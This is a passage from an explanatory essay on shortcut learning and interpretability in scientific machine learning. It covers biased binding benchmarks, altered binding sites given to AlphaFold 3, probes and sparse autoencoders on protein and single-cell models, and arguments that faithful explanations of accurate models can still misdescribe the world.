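One rule required an alkyne, a benzene ring and a hydroxyl group. Benzene was not among the 20 features most correlated with binding, probably because many non-binding molecules contained it too. The researchers therefore added non-binding molecules that had two of the three required fragments. Models then had to use all three fragments, and they missed fewer of the relevant atoms.

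However, the models still highlighted irrelevant atoms, especially ethers. In ZINC12, ethers often occur together with benzene rings and alkynes, so they were correlated with binding although they were not part of the rule. When Sundar and Colwell adjusted for how often fragments occur together in the database as a whole, the strongest remaining correlations were between the three required groups. This fits the earlier finding that the networks picked up other fragments even though McCloskey's balanced data contained molecules with every partial combination of the required groups.

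### Predicting binding without the protein

Real binding data contain easier shortcuts than these. DUD-E, a widely used benchmark, covers 102 proteins and contains 22,886 ligands known to bind to them and over a million decoys. McCloskey's ADRB2 molecules came from it. In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network for each protein on three-dimensional grids showing a ligand in the protein's binding site, and the average AUC was 0.98. When they retrained the networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein, the average AUC was still 0.98.

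This shows that the ligands alone were enough, but a network trained with the protein might still have used it. So the researchers also took the networks trained on complete grids and removed the protein only at test time. The AUC changed by 0.0006 on average, which means the networks had ignored the protein.

Two features of the benchmark make this possible. Ligands for the same protein tend to resemble each other, often because chemists developed them from one another. A method that gives a molecule the same label as its nearest neighbours had an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins. DUD-E also uses decoys that look unlike the known ligands, to avoid including molecules that actually bind, and this difference gave the networks a second cue.

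Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the decoys by replacing them with ligands of other proteins. They tested each ligand-only network on its own protein, on proteins with a similar function and on unrelated ones.

| Tested on | AUC with original decoys | AUC with other proteins' ligands as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Proteins with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
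| Unrelated proteins | 0.618 | 0.500 |

A network given no information about the protein cannot legitimately predict binding to an unrelated protein. Its AUC of 0.618 came from recognising decoys, and fell to exactly chance when the decoys changed. The 0.927 in the first row reflects resemblance among a protein's ligands. This resemblance can help find more molecules of a familiar kind, but it reveals little about how they bind.

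### How a shortcut spoils the explanation

Hadfield, Scantlebury and Deane (2023), in *Exploring the ability of machine learning-based virtual screening models*, combined these real ligands with an invented binding rule. They surrounded each ligand with random points standing for parts of a protein. A ligand counted as binding if one of its atoms could form a hydrogen bond with a suitable point less than 4 ångströms away (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With ligands from ZINC, a model that wasn't given the points was right 52% of the time, so models had to learn the spatial rule.

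For a second group of datasets, the researchers took ligands from DUD-E with their real labels and redrew the points until the rule agreed with each label. A model could then predict the label from either the rule or the ligand's appearance. Appearance alone gave 98% to 99% accuracy on balanced data. The researchers tested every model's explanations on the same 500 new examples. They deleted one atom at a time, recorded the change in the prediction and computed an attribution AUC.

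| Model | Trained on ZINC ligands | Trained on DUD-E ligands (five proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, cutoff 4 Å | 0.89 | 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Random forest, cutoff 4.5 Å | 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| Random forest, cutoff 5 Å | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| PointVS, a graph network | 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.84 |

Every model's attributions matched the binding rule less well after training on data with a shortcut. The random forests received only pairs of atoms closer than a fixed cutoff. Attributions worsened least for the forest with the correct cutoff of 4 ångströms, while a cutoff wrong by one ångström brought some attributions close to chance. So building in knowledge of the cutoff helped a great deal here, but only when it was accurate.

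Class imbalance may also explain part of the decline. Between 93% and 98% of the DUD-E ligands were decoys, while the ZINC data were evenly split. PointVS did best, with 0.93, on a dataset from another benchmark that had a weaker shortcut and was less imbalanced.

### Changing the binding pocket

Researchers may know roughly where binding happens even when nobody knows the exact rule. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used such knowledge to audit three networks that predict whether a drug interacts with a protein from the drug's formula and the protein's sequence of amino acids. The proteins were kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, and a database lists the amino acids that form kinases' binding pockets. Of 379 proteins in the test data, 208 had usable annotations.

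The researchers masked or replaced some amino acids in the pocket, recorded the change in the network's output, and repeated this with an equal number of amino acids elsewhere. If p is the median change for the pocket and q the median change elsewhere, the reasoning score is |p| / (|p| + |q|), averaged over the test pairs. A score above 0.5 means the network responds more to changes in the pocket than to changes elsewhere.

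| Network | AUC | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvDTI | 0.876 | 0.414 |
| DeepDTA | 0.907 | 0.441 |
| TAPB | 0.882 | 0.521 |

The most accurate network was not the most sensitive to the pocket. TAPB, which scored highest for sensitivity, has an attention mechanism that uses information about the target protein. It scored 0.586 when the researchers replaced amino acids with similar ones, but fell below 0.5, to 0.440, when they masked them.

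The scores below 0.5 are also hard to interpret. Amino acids in the pocket were mostly next to each other in the sequence, while the comparison changes were scattered. Scattered changes disturb more of the short stretches that a convolutional network processes, so they could have a larger effect even on a network that uses the pocket properly. Tarantino and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The ranking of the three networks, which held for both kinds of change, is more reliable than the scores.

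### Altered binding sites in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein together with its ligand. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 93% of ligands correctly when given the binding site, compared with about 60% for a conventional physics-based program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether the predictions of AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 depend on the contacts that hold a ligand in place.

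Their main example was the kinase CDK2 with ATP, the molecule that supplies its phosphate groups. They made three versions of the protein, each with all 11 amino acids that touch ATP replaced. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly all the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings filled the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

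With glycine, all four models still put ATP in its usual place. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the filled pocket, and the other two moved it only partly out. Some predictions had overlapping atoms. The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1, a kinase complex outside their training data. Three models barely moved the ligand in any version of the protein, and RoseTTAFold All-Atom had failed even on the unaltered one.

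Masters and colleagues simulated the physical motion of CDK2 and ATP to check what ought to happen. The probability of finding ATP bound was 0.61 for the natural protein, 0.42 with the glycine replacement, and 0.00 with either of the other replacements. The predictions for those other two replacements were therefore clearly wrong, but the glycine predictions were not.

The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers blocked glucose's hydrogen-bonding groups one at a time, Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket immediately, and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with a strongly positive one, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the molecule partly out of its pocket, while the other two models hardly moved it.

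### Objections and replies

The *Peer Review File* published with the study contains several objections. One reviewer pointed out that developers built these models for pairs known to bind, so their failure to reject impossible pairs is perhaps unsurprising. Another argued that the models' confidence scores had dropped for the altered proteins, which would warn a careful user.

Masters and colleagues responded by running AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in natural proteins. After the alterations, it still put 42% to 52% in the original position. The alterations had some effect, but confidence is a poor safeguard. The reviewers also asked for laboratory evidence that the altered proteins no longer bind, but the study has only simulations, and only for a few of its cases.

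A third objection concerned the cause of the result. Before making a prediction, AlphaFold 3 searches databases for related sequences and known structures. Changing a few amino acids leaves the search results almost the same, so the network gets nearly the same input. Masters and colleagues accept this explanation, which makes the result less surprising but no less relevant to a scientist who wants to know which amino acids matter for binding.

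Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, offer some support for it. They made deliberately disruptive changes to 200 proteins. On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins after 40% of their amino acids were changed. ESMFold, which does not use related sequences, changed its predictions after far fewer mutations. The two models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. It also does not show that ESMFold's new structures are right. The firmest evidence comes from 15 proteins that switch to another fold in the laboratory when particular regions mutate. AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original fold for these proteins.

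None of the four development teams appears to have published a reply to Masters and colleagues. AlphaFold 3's developers had already reported a related limit. According to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, the protein cereblon is open without its ligand and closed with it, but the model predicts the closed shape in both cases. A newer system, IsoDDE, makes real gains on some of the hardest cases, according to couteiral's essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. IsoDDE's makers have released little information about it.

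Results are more favourable for Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 that also predicts how strongly a ligand binds. In *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states*, its predictions for kinases, including ones with drug-resistance mutations, correlated at 0.81 to 0.82 with measured drug potency. Predicting each value from the drug's average potency gave a correlation of only 0.53, so the model was doing more than recognising potent drugs. *BoltzOmics* covers a wider range of proteins and gives correlations of about 0.75 for natural proteins and 0.48 to 0.60 for mutated ones, where conventional docking programs reached at most about 0.40.

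These mutations are much milder than filling a whole pocket with phenylalanine, and a model could predict their effects well from similar past measurements. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* gives a reason to suspect this. Boltz-2 found ligands for one protein about as well as computationally intensive physical simulations, but did worse than simple docking for another. It tended to do better when the ligands resembled those in a database that supplied much of its training data.

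## What the internals of large scientific models reveal

Masters and colleagues changed a protein and recorded what AlphaFold 3 predicted. Other researchers examine the computation between input and prediction. Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A network trained on millions of proteins or cells may have picked up regularities that no biologist has noticed, and its activations are the obvious place to look for them. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, call this search "learning from the learners".

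### Probes

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A researcher might use one to test whether a protein model distinguishes the amino acids in binding sites from the others.

1. She runs proteins with known binding sites through the network and records one layer's activations at each amino acid.
2. She trains a linear model, usually a logistic regression, to estimate from these records the probability that an amino acid belongs to a binding site. The network itself stays unchanged.
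3. She tests the probe on proteins that it was not trained on.

If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and the network's output is 3a. A probe can recover b perfectly, but changing b has no effect on the output. Unused information is common because the loss often doesn't penalize keeping it, and because it may be correlated with information the network does use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require, and evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters.

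Activation patching tests whether a network uses a quantity that a probe can read from its activations. The researcher shifts the activations in the direction that the probe associates with the quantity, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the output changes as expected. If it changes, the output depends on what she altered, but the test doesn't show what the network computes with it. If it doesn't change, the network may still use the quantity, because later parts of a network can partly compensate for the damage.

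### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a probe to look only for quantities they have already thought of. With a sparse autoencoder, they don't have to choose quantities in advance, because it learns a long list of items, called features, and rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few of them.

The list has to be long because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its activation alone is hard to interpret. Activations of (−1, 1.74) could be twice the second direction, or three times the second plus one each of the first and third, because the three directions add up to zero. Choosing the combination with the fewest active concepts gives twice the second direction.

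A sparse autoencoder applies the same preference to hundreds of neurons. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the directions and the strengths to reproduce the activations as closely as possible. A penalty on the strengths, or a rule that keeps only the largest few, makes most of them zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

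Hu and colleagues note that autoencoders trained separately on the same network can differ in individual features, so one autoencoder's decomposition is not the only possible one. Like a successful probe, a feature describes what the activations contain, but showing that the network uses that feature requires a further test.

### Binding sites in ESM-2

ESM-2 is a protein language model, a transformer trained only on amino-acid sequences, without labels for structure or function. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains that its developers hid about 15% of the amino acids and trained it to predict them from the rest.

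*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of a small version of ESM-2, with six layers of 320 neurons each, for five million proteins. Each autoencoder had 10,240 features. To label the features, the researchers compared where each one was active with 433 kinds of annotation in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They counted a match when the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

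In the best layer, 2,548 features matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The features covered up to 143 concepts, including binding sites, zinc fingers and other structural motifs, while the neurons covered 15. But the autoencoder had 32 times as many features as there were neurons, and the shares that matched were closer, at 25% of features and 14% of neurons. The scoring was also lenient, giving a feature full credit for recall if it was active somewhere in every annotated region, even though a region can be hundreds of amino acids long.

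A control experiment gives better evidence that the features reflect learning. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. These had hundreds of features for particular amino acids, which are present in the input, but none for the biological concepts. Larger models also have features for more of these concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) matched features to 233 of 476 concepts in a version of ESM-2 with three billion parameters, compared with 72 to 95 in the small one.

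The evidence that ESM-2 uses these features is weaker. Simon and Zou chose three that respond to collagen-like stretches, in which every third amino acid is glycine. When they strengthened one of these features at a single glycine, the model gave a higher probability to glycine three positions later. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where they changed them. This is convincing for a very simple pattern, but they did not repeat the test for binding sites.

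### A transformer that learned Sudoku

A puzzle with known rules allows stricter tests. In Sudoku, a player fills a grid of 81 cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles. For each puzzle, the training data listed the clues and then a solver program's moves in order, including wrong guesses that the program later withdrew. The transformer learned to predict the next move and solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

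The researchers first trained probes to read which digit was in each cell, but accuracy never rose above about 80%. They then trained probes to read whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. In the middle layers, these probes were right about all 243 combinations. The network had organised its information around the puzzle's constraints, which are enough to work out which digits a cell can still take. The first probes alone might have suggested that the network represented the board only roughly.

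Patching suggested that the network uses this information. On 300 boards, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's top prediction changed in about 99% of cases. But it changed about as often when they patched the earliest layers, where the organised representation had not yet formed, so the 99% figure is weak evidence on its own. The fall in the original move's score is more informative, because it was largest at the layer where the representation appears.

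The clearest evidence comes from the last layer, which contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Every cell has at least one such neuron. The researchers took 1,000 boards with two such cells and disabled the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct move there fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly.

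These neurons probably formed partly because the solver that produced the training data always filled such cells first. The researchers also found the right description partly because they knew the rules of Sudoku. Someone who didn't know that boxes mattered could have stopped at the 80% probe.

### Co-expression in single-cell models

Results are less encouraging for models of gene activity. Biologists can measure the expression (activity) of thousands of genes in a single cell. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down, and biologists want to know which genes each factor regulates. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on roughly 30 million and 33 million cells to predict parts of a cell's expression from the rest.

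A model can predict one gene's expression from another's without representing how genes regulate each other. If gene A activates both B and C, B and C rise and fall together, so the model can predict B from C very well even though neither affects the other. Here A is a confounder, and the prediction fails once an experimenter switches off C alone.

Transformers compute attention weights, which set how much the representation of one gene draws on that of another. Several research groups had treated high attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this against experiments that turned down one gene at a time in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and RPE1, a retinal cell line. For each gene turned down, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes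 by their attention score and measured how well the ranking picked out those whose expression had changed.

| Ranking of genes by | AUC in K562 | AUC in RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the gene turned down | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of each gene's expression | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three such single-gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |

Ranking genes by their variance gives the same order whichever gene the experimenters turned down, so the ranking cannot reflect what that gene regulates. It still did much better than attention. Some genes vary more and are more likely to change in any experiment. Adding attention to the three combined statistics changed the AUC by less than 0.001 in both cell lines. Attention had looked better than correlation in RPE1, apparently because it was a better stand-in for these statistics.

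Kendiukhov also disabled the attention components that best matched known regulation, and performance hardly changed. Disabling random ones lowered the AUC only from 0.704 to 0.697, so this experiment is weak evidence either way. The study as a whole also lacked a positive control, a method known to recover regulation from such data. Turning down a gene also causes indirect changes, which even a perfect map of direct regulation would not fully predict.

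Regulation might be stored somewhere other than in attention. Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) therefore decomposed the activations of all 18 layers of Geneformer into 82,525 features. About 52% matched a catalogued pathway, protein interaction or similar entry. Switching off a feature typically disturbed predictions for that feature's own genes 2.4 times as much as predictions for other genes. The same test on scGPT found no such difference, perhaps because the test used placeholder expression values.

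Geneformer looks as successful as ESM-2 by these numbers, but it did poorly on an experimental test. The study compared untreated cells with cells in which experimenters had turned down one of 48 transcription factors. The features that responded matched the factor's known targets for only three of the 48. Autoencoders trained on a wider range of tissues raised the count to five, mostly different factors. The list of known targets is incomplete, which would lower the count, and the choice of autoencoder also matters. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found that changing only the autoencoder's training data raised a measure of biological coherence by 16 percentage points. Even so, three or five out of 48 is very low for a model whose features match so many catalogue entries. Genes in the same pathway are often expressed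 together, so a model that had learned only co-expression would produce those matches too.

### Predicting the effect of a perturbation

If single-cell models had learned regulation in a form that these methods miss, the models should at least predict what happens when an experimenter changes a gene. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models, including Geneformer and scGPT, with predictions that need almost no modelling.

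Their first dataset covered K562 cells in which experimenters had turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested them on the remaining 62 pairs. The simple baseline added the two genes' separate effects. If a gene's expression on a log scale is 5.0 normally, 6.0 with A turned up and 4.5 with B turned up, the baseline predicts 6.0 + 4.5 − 5.0 = 5.5 with both turned up. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline. Addition cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects, but the models were no better at finding these than a baseline that predicted no change.

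The second test used genes that the models had never seen perturbed, in three datasets from K562 and RPE1 cells. None of the deep models consistently beat predicting the average of all the perturbations in the training data. A linear model did best when it had perturbation data from the other cell line, whereas pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells added little. Geneformer and two of the other models were not designed for this task and needed an added linear output step, which may explain their poor results, but scGPT was designed for it.

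Critics have mainly questioned how the models are scored. Perturbed cells often differ from untreated cells in similar ways whichever gene was changed, so predicting the average change can score very well. *Systema*, a 2025 benchmark, found that this average performed comparably to scGPT and two other models across ten datasets. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, an October 2025 rebuttal, argues that the models' poor results are largely due to the metrics. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes scoring models on scales whose reference points are a deliberately uninformative prediction and a good one. It also finds that giving more weight to informative genes during training improves the models.

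Newer work supports parts of both positions. In *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects*, Zhu and Jerby (2025) describe a model that consistently outperformed scGPT and other leading methods, but they agree that common metrics make trivial predictions look good. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* (ICML 2026) found that, across nine datasets, simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the cases, which leaves many where a better model could help. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (July 2026) examined a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus, and still found no advantage for deep models on four datasets.

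Deep models can therefore sometimes beat simple baselines. But beating the average shows only that a model captures something specific to each perturbation, as *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) puts it. It does not show that the model has learned which gene regulates which.

### What separates the cases

The clearest difference is whether the training task requires the knowledge that researchers later look for. The Sudoku network could not have predicted legal moves without tracking rows, columns and boxes. Evolution tends to preserve the amino acids in a binding site, so recognising the site helps ESM-2 fill in a hidden one. A model can predict a gene's activity in an undisturbed cell from co-expression alone, and nothing in the loss favours regulation over co-expression. This would also explain why data from perturbation experiments helped the linear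 model so much more than another atlas of undisturbed cells.

The tests were also easier in the successful cases. The features in ESM-2 and Geneformer both matched existing catalogues, and Geneformer's shortcomings appeared only when Kendiukhov compared its features with results from experiments on cells. Nobody has tested most of the ESM-2 features in an equivalent way. A model can also recognise a binding site from conserved amino acids without capturing why a molecule binds there, and AlphaFold 3 kept placing ATP in pockets that could no longer hold it.

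Posner and colleagues cite the single-cell models and transformers trained on planetary orbits to support their view that explanation must be built into learning. The Sudoku network is a partial counterexample, since nobody built the rules into it. But its training data came from a program that followed those rules exactly, and such data are rare in nature.

### Looking for a new discovery

Nearly all of these successes recovered something that biologists or puzzle solvers already knew. That is a sensible way to check a method, but scientists want it to work where the answers are not already known. Like Oh and Jin, Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as only a hypothesis about the world. They want it tested with evidence independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. A confirmed discovery would then need a specific claim that was new when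 the researchers made it, and an experiment or fresh data that supported the claim and ruled out the likely confounders. The model's internals should also have contributed to the discovery, for example by pointing to a quantity that researchers would otherwise have overlooked.

It is hard to establish that a model's feature reveals something new. One feature in ESM-2 was active on a protein that had no label for the corresponding motif in Swiss-Prot, but Simon and Zou found the motif recorded in another database, so the feature was right but the fact was already known. Absence from every database is also weak evidence of novelty, because the databases are small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main collection of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025. Simon and Zou also suggested binding sites that no database lists,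 but these still need validation, as do the stabilising amino acids that *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* proposed in September 2026.

The best candidate so far concerns Alzheimer's disease. The interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and its chemical marks. Its developer, Prima Mente, had used it to detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) reports that probes could recover both the chemical marks and the fragment lengths from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, combined with attributions, then identified nine features that accounted for most of the model's performance at detecting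 the disease. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most.

The researchers tested the idea without Pleiades. They selected 11 of 2,478 measures of fragment length in different regions of the genome and used them to fit a logistic regression. On 25 people from a separate study, the regression had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on the chemical marks. This was an out-of-distribution test because these people differed from the group used to fit the model in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them and possibly in how their samples were handled.

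Goodfire calls this the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model on its *Life Sciences* page. But with 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps widely with the interval for the chemical marks (0.29 to 0.79). Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length could reflect a confounder or the way the data were collected. When the company published the result, larger studies were under way, and no laboratory experiment had yet linked fragment length to the disease. The result is a new, testable hypothesis that came from a model's internals, which is more than the other cases offer. It is not yet a confirmed discovery, and no other published result appears to be one either.

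## Why a faithful explanation of an accurate model can still be false of the world

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18 networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. They deliberately chose targets with no believable link to the X-ray, whereas a link between DNA fragments in the blood and Alzheimer's disease is at least believable. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

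The more than 25,000 X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers say that the models found no hidden truth about beans or beer, but that the predictions weren't luck either. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, says in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that such models rely on confounders like differences in X-ray equipment and clinics' markers on the images. A network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. ZME Science reports that networks identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. However, it also calls the AUCs for beans and beer accuracy, so these percentages may not be accuracy either.

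Knowing the clinic can be enough to reach an AUC of this size, just as knowing the hospital was for pneumonia. If two clinics supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 60% of patients at the first avoid beer but only 20% at the second, ranking all of the first clinic's X-rays above the second's gives an AUC of about 0.71.

Removing the cues helped only marginally. Hill says in the Dartmouth Health statement that a network prevented from learning one cue would learn another it had ignored. Gradient starvation would produce this pattern, because the weaker cues get little training signal until the dominant one is gone. Hill and colleagues conclude that researchers must set a higher threshold for studies that use such networks to report new medical attributes in images.

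### If the target had sounded plausible

Suppose the same team had tried to predict depression and got the same AUC of 0.73. The same confounders could have produced that result, since clinics could differ in their rates of depression just as they differ in their patients' diets. A heat map would not have exposed the mistake. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a later paper on the language people use about AI, notes that the bean predictions also came with spurious heat maps. The main difference is that the researchers would have had a plausible explanation, because depression can affect how much people move, which might affect their knees. Reviewers would then have had less reason to look for clinic markers. Beer is already a borderline case, since heavy drinking can contribute to gout and weaken bones.

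Testing a network at another hospital might not expose a shortcut. If women avoid beer more often than men in most places, a network that predicts beer avoidance by inferring sex from the knee bones would pass the test, and a faithful heat map would highlight real anatomy. A scientist who concluded that beer changes knees would still be mistaken.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and structure

Oh and Jin argue that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap. Their argument has these steps:

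1. Training makes a model approximate a phenomenon. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match the phenomenon's outcomes.
2. An explanation approximates the model. Faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches what the model computes.
3. The scientist wants to know the phenomenon's structure, meaning its causes, its mechanism or what would happen if something changed.
4. Two models can make identical predictions by different internal routes, of which only one resembles the phenomenon.
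5. Both models can be perfectly accurate, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations.
6. Accuracy and faithfulness therefore cannot tell the scientist which of the two models she has, however she combines them.

Suppose a flat crystal grows in rows, with one atom in the first row, two in the second, and so on. A network learns to predict the total number of atoms from the number of rows, n, by computing n(n + 1)/2. For ten rows it predicts 55, and its predictions are correct for every n. A faithful explanation of the network would be that it multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, but no such process occurs in the crystal, where atoms accumulate row by row.

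Another network might add up the rows one at a time. A scientist who explained that network would reach a true belief about crystals, but Oh and Jin say this would be luck. Her evidence is a perfect test score and a faithful explanation, and a colleague with the multiplying network has the same evidence for a false belief.

Perfect models are rare, so a more ordinary case may matter more in practice. Oh and Jin draw an example from the COVID-19 networks of DeGrave and colleagues, where how a patient was positioned for the X-ray was related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If this relation held perfectly in every hospital that researchers could reach, a network that used positioning would make the same predictions there as one that used signs of disease. Testing at one more hospital would expose the shortcut only if the relation failed there.

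One patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would settle the question. By assumption no hospital has such a patient, so researchers have to create the case. They could add signs of disease to an image without changing the patient's position, much as Cooke and colleagues did with their image editor, or find a ward that positions everybody the same way. Both require knowledge about the disease or the hospital that the test score and the explanation don't provide.

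Following the philosopher Emily Sullivan, Oh and Jin distinguish how-actually explanations, which identify how a phenomenon really works, from how-possibly explanations, which describe a way it might work. They argue that an explained model can still supply a how-possibly explanation, but only if the proposal fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose workings are known, or can be tested on the phenomenon itself. Goodfire's finding about fragment length meets the last of these conditions, since the researchers could test it on other people without the network. Without such conditions, a clinic marker on a knee X-ray would be an equally good candidate for a how-possibly explanation.

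### Many equally accurate models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that there are often many models to explain, not just the one that the argument so far assumes. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. Training favours a shortcut in every model if it improves the in-distribution score, but here the score doesn't favour any model over the others, so something arbitrary, such as the random starting weights, determines which one the scientist gets.

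Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered, with a transmission rate of β and an average infectious period of D days. At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, and the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β or D separately. The table works out two cases.

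| β, per day | D, in days | Early growth rate, per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |

In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, epidemic models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the starting value used in training for D, the length of time people remain infectious. The equations were exactly right, because the researchers used the same ones to generate the data. Anyone can read D off a fitted model, so an explanation that reports it is perfectly faithful to the model, but the value can still be badly wrong. Epidemiologists address this by using other evidence, such as measurements of how the virus develops in patients.

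A genetic example is closer to how scientists use feature attribution. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell which ones affect a trait. A common solution is to group the correlated variants and use one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of the pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants. The models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants and was only weakly related to their performance on the British ones (a rank correlation of 0.135). Geneticists who explained different models from this set would list different variants.

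Deep networks behave similarly. The same researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two of these networks typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings. Copies of a larger model with more pretraining disagreed less, but still on 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

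A scientist could explain many models and believe only what the explanations have in common. This would protect her from findings that depend on the random seed, but not from a cue that every model relies on. For example, every copy of the stars-and-moons network would probably rely on position. D'Amour and colleagues compared predictions but did not compute attributions, so it is also unclear how much the explanations would vary in practice.

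### Evidence that links the model to its target

Sullivan is more hopeful than Oh and Jin, although they borrow from her. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2019) asks whether scientists give up understanding when they use opaque models. She has since restated her answer that opacity need not prevent understanding. She sees a larger problem in link uncertainty, her term for uncertainty about how the model connects to the phenomenon. Jensen (2026) summarises her view in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* before re-examining it. On this view, models provide how-possibly explanations until scientists have reduced link uncertainty.

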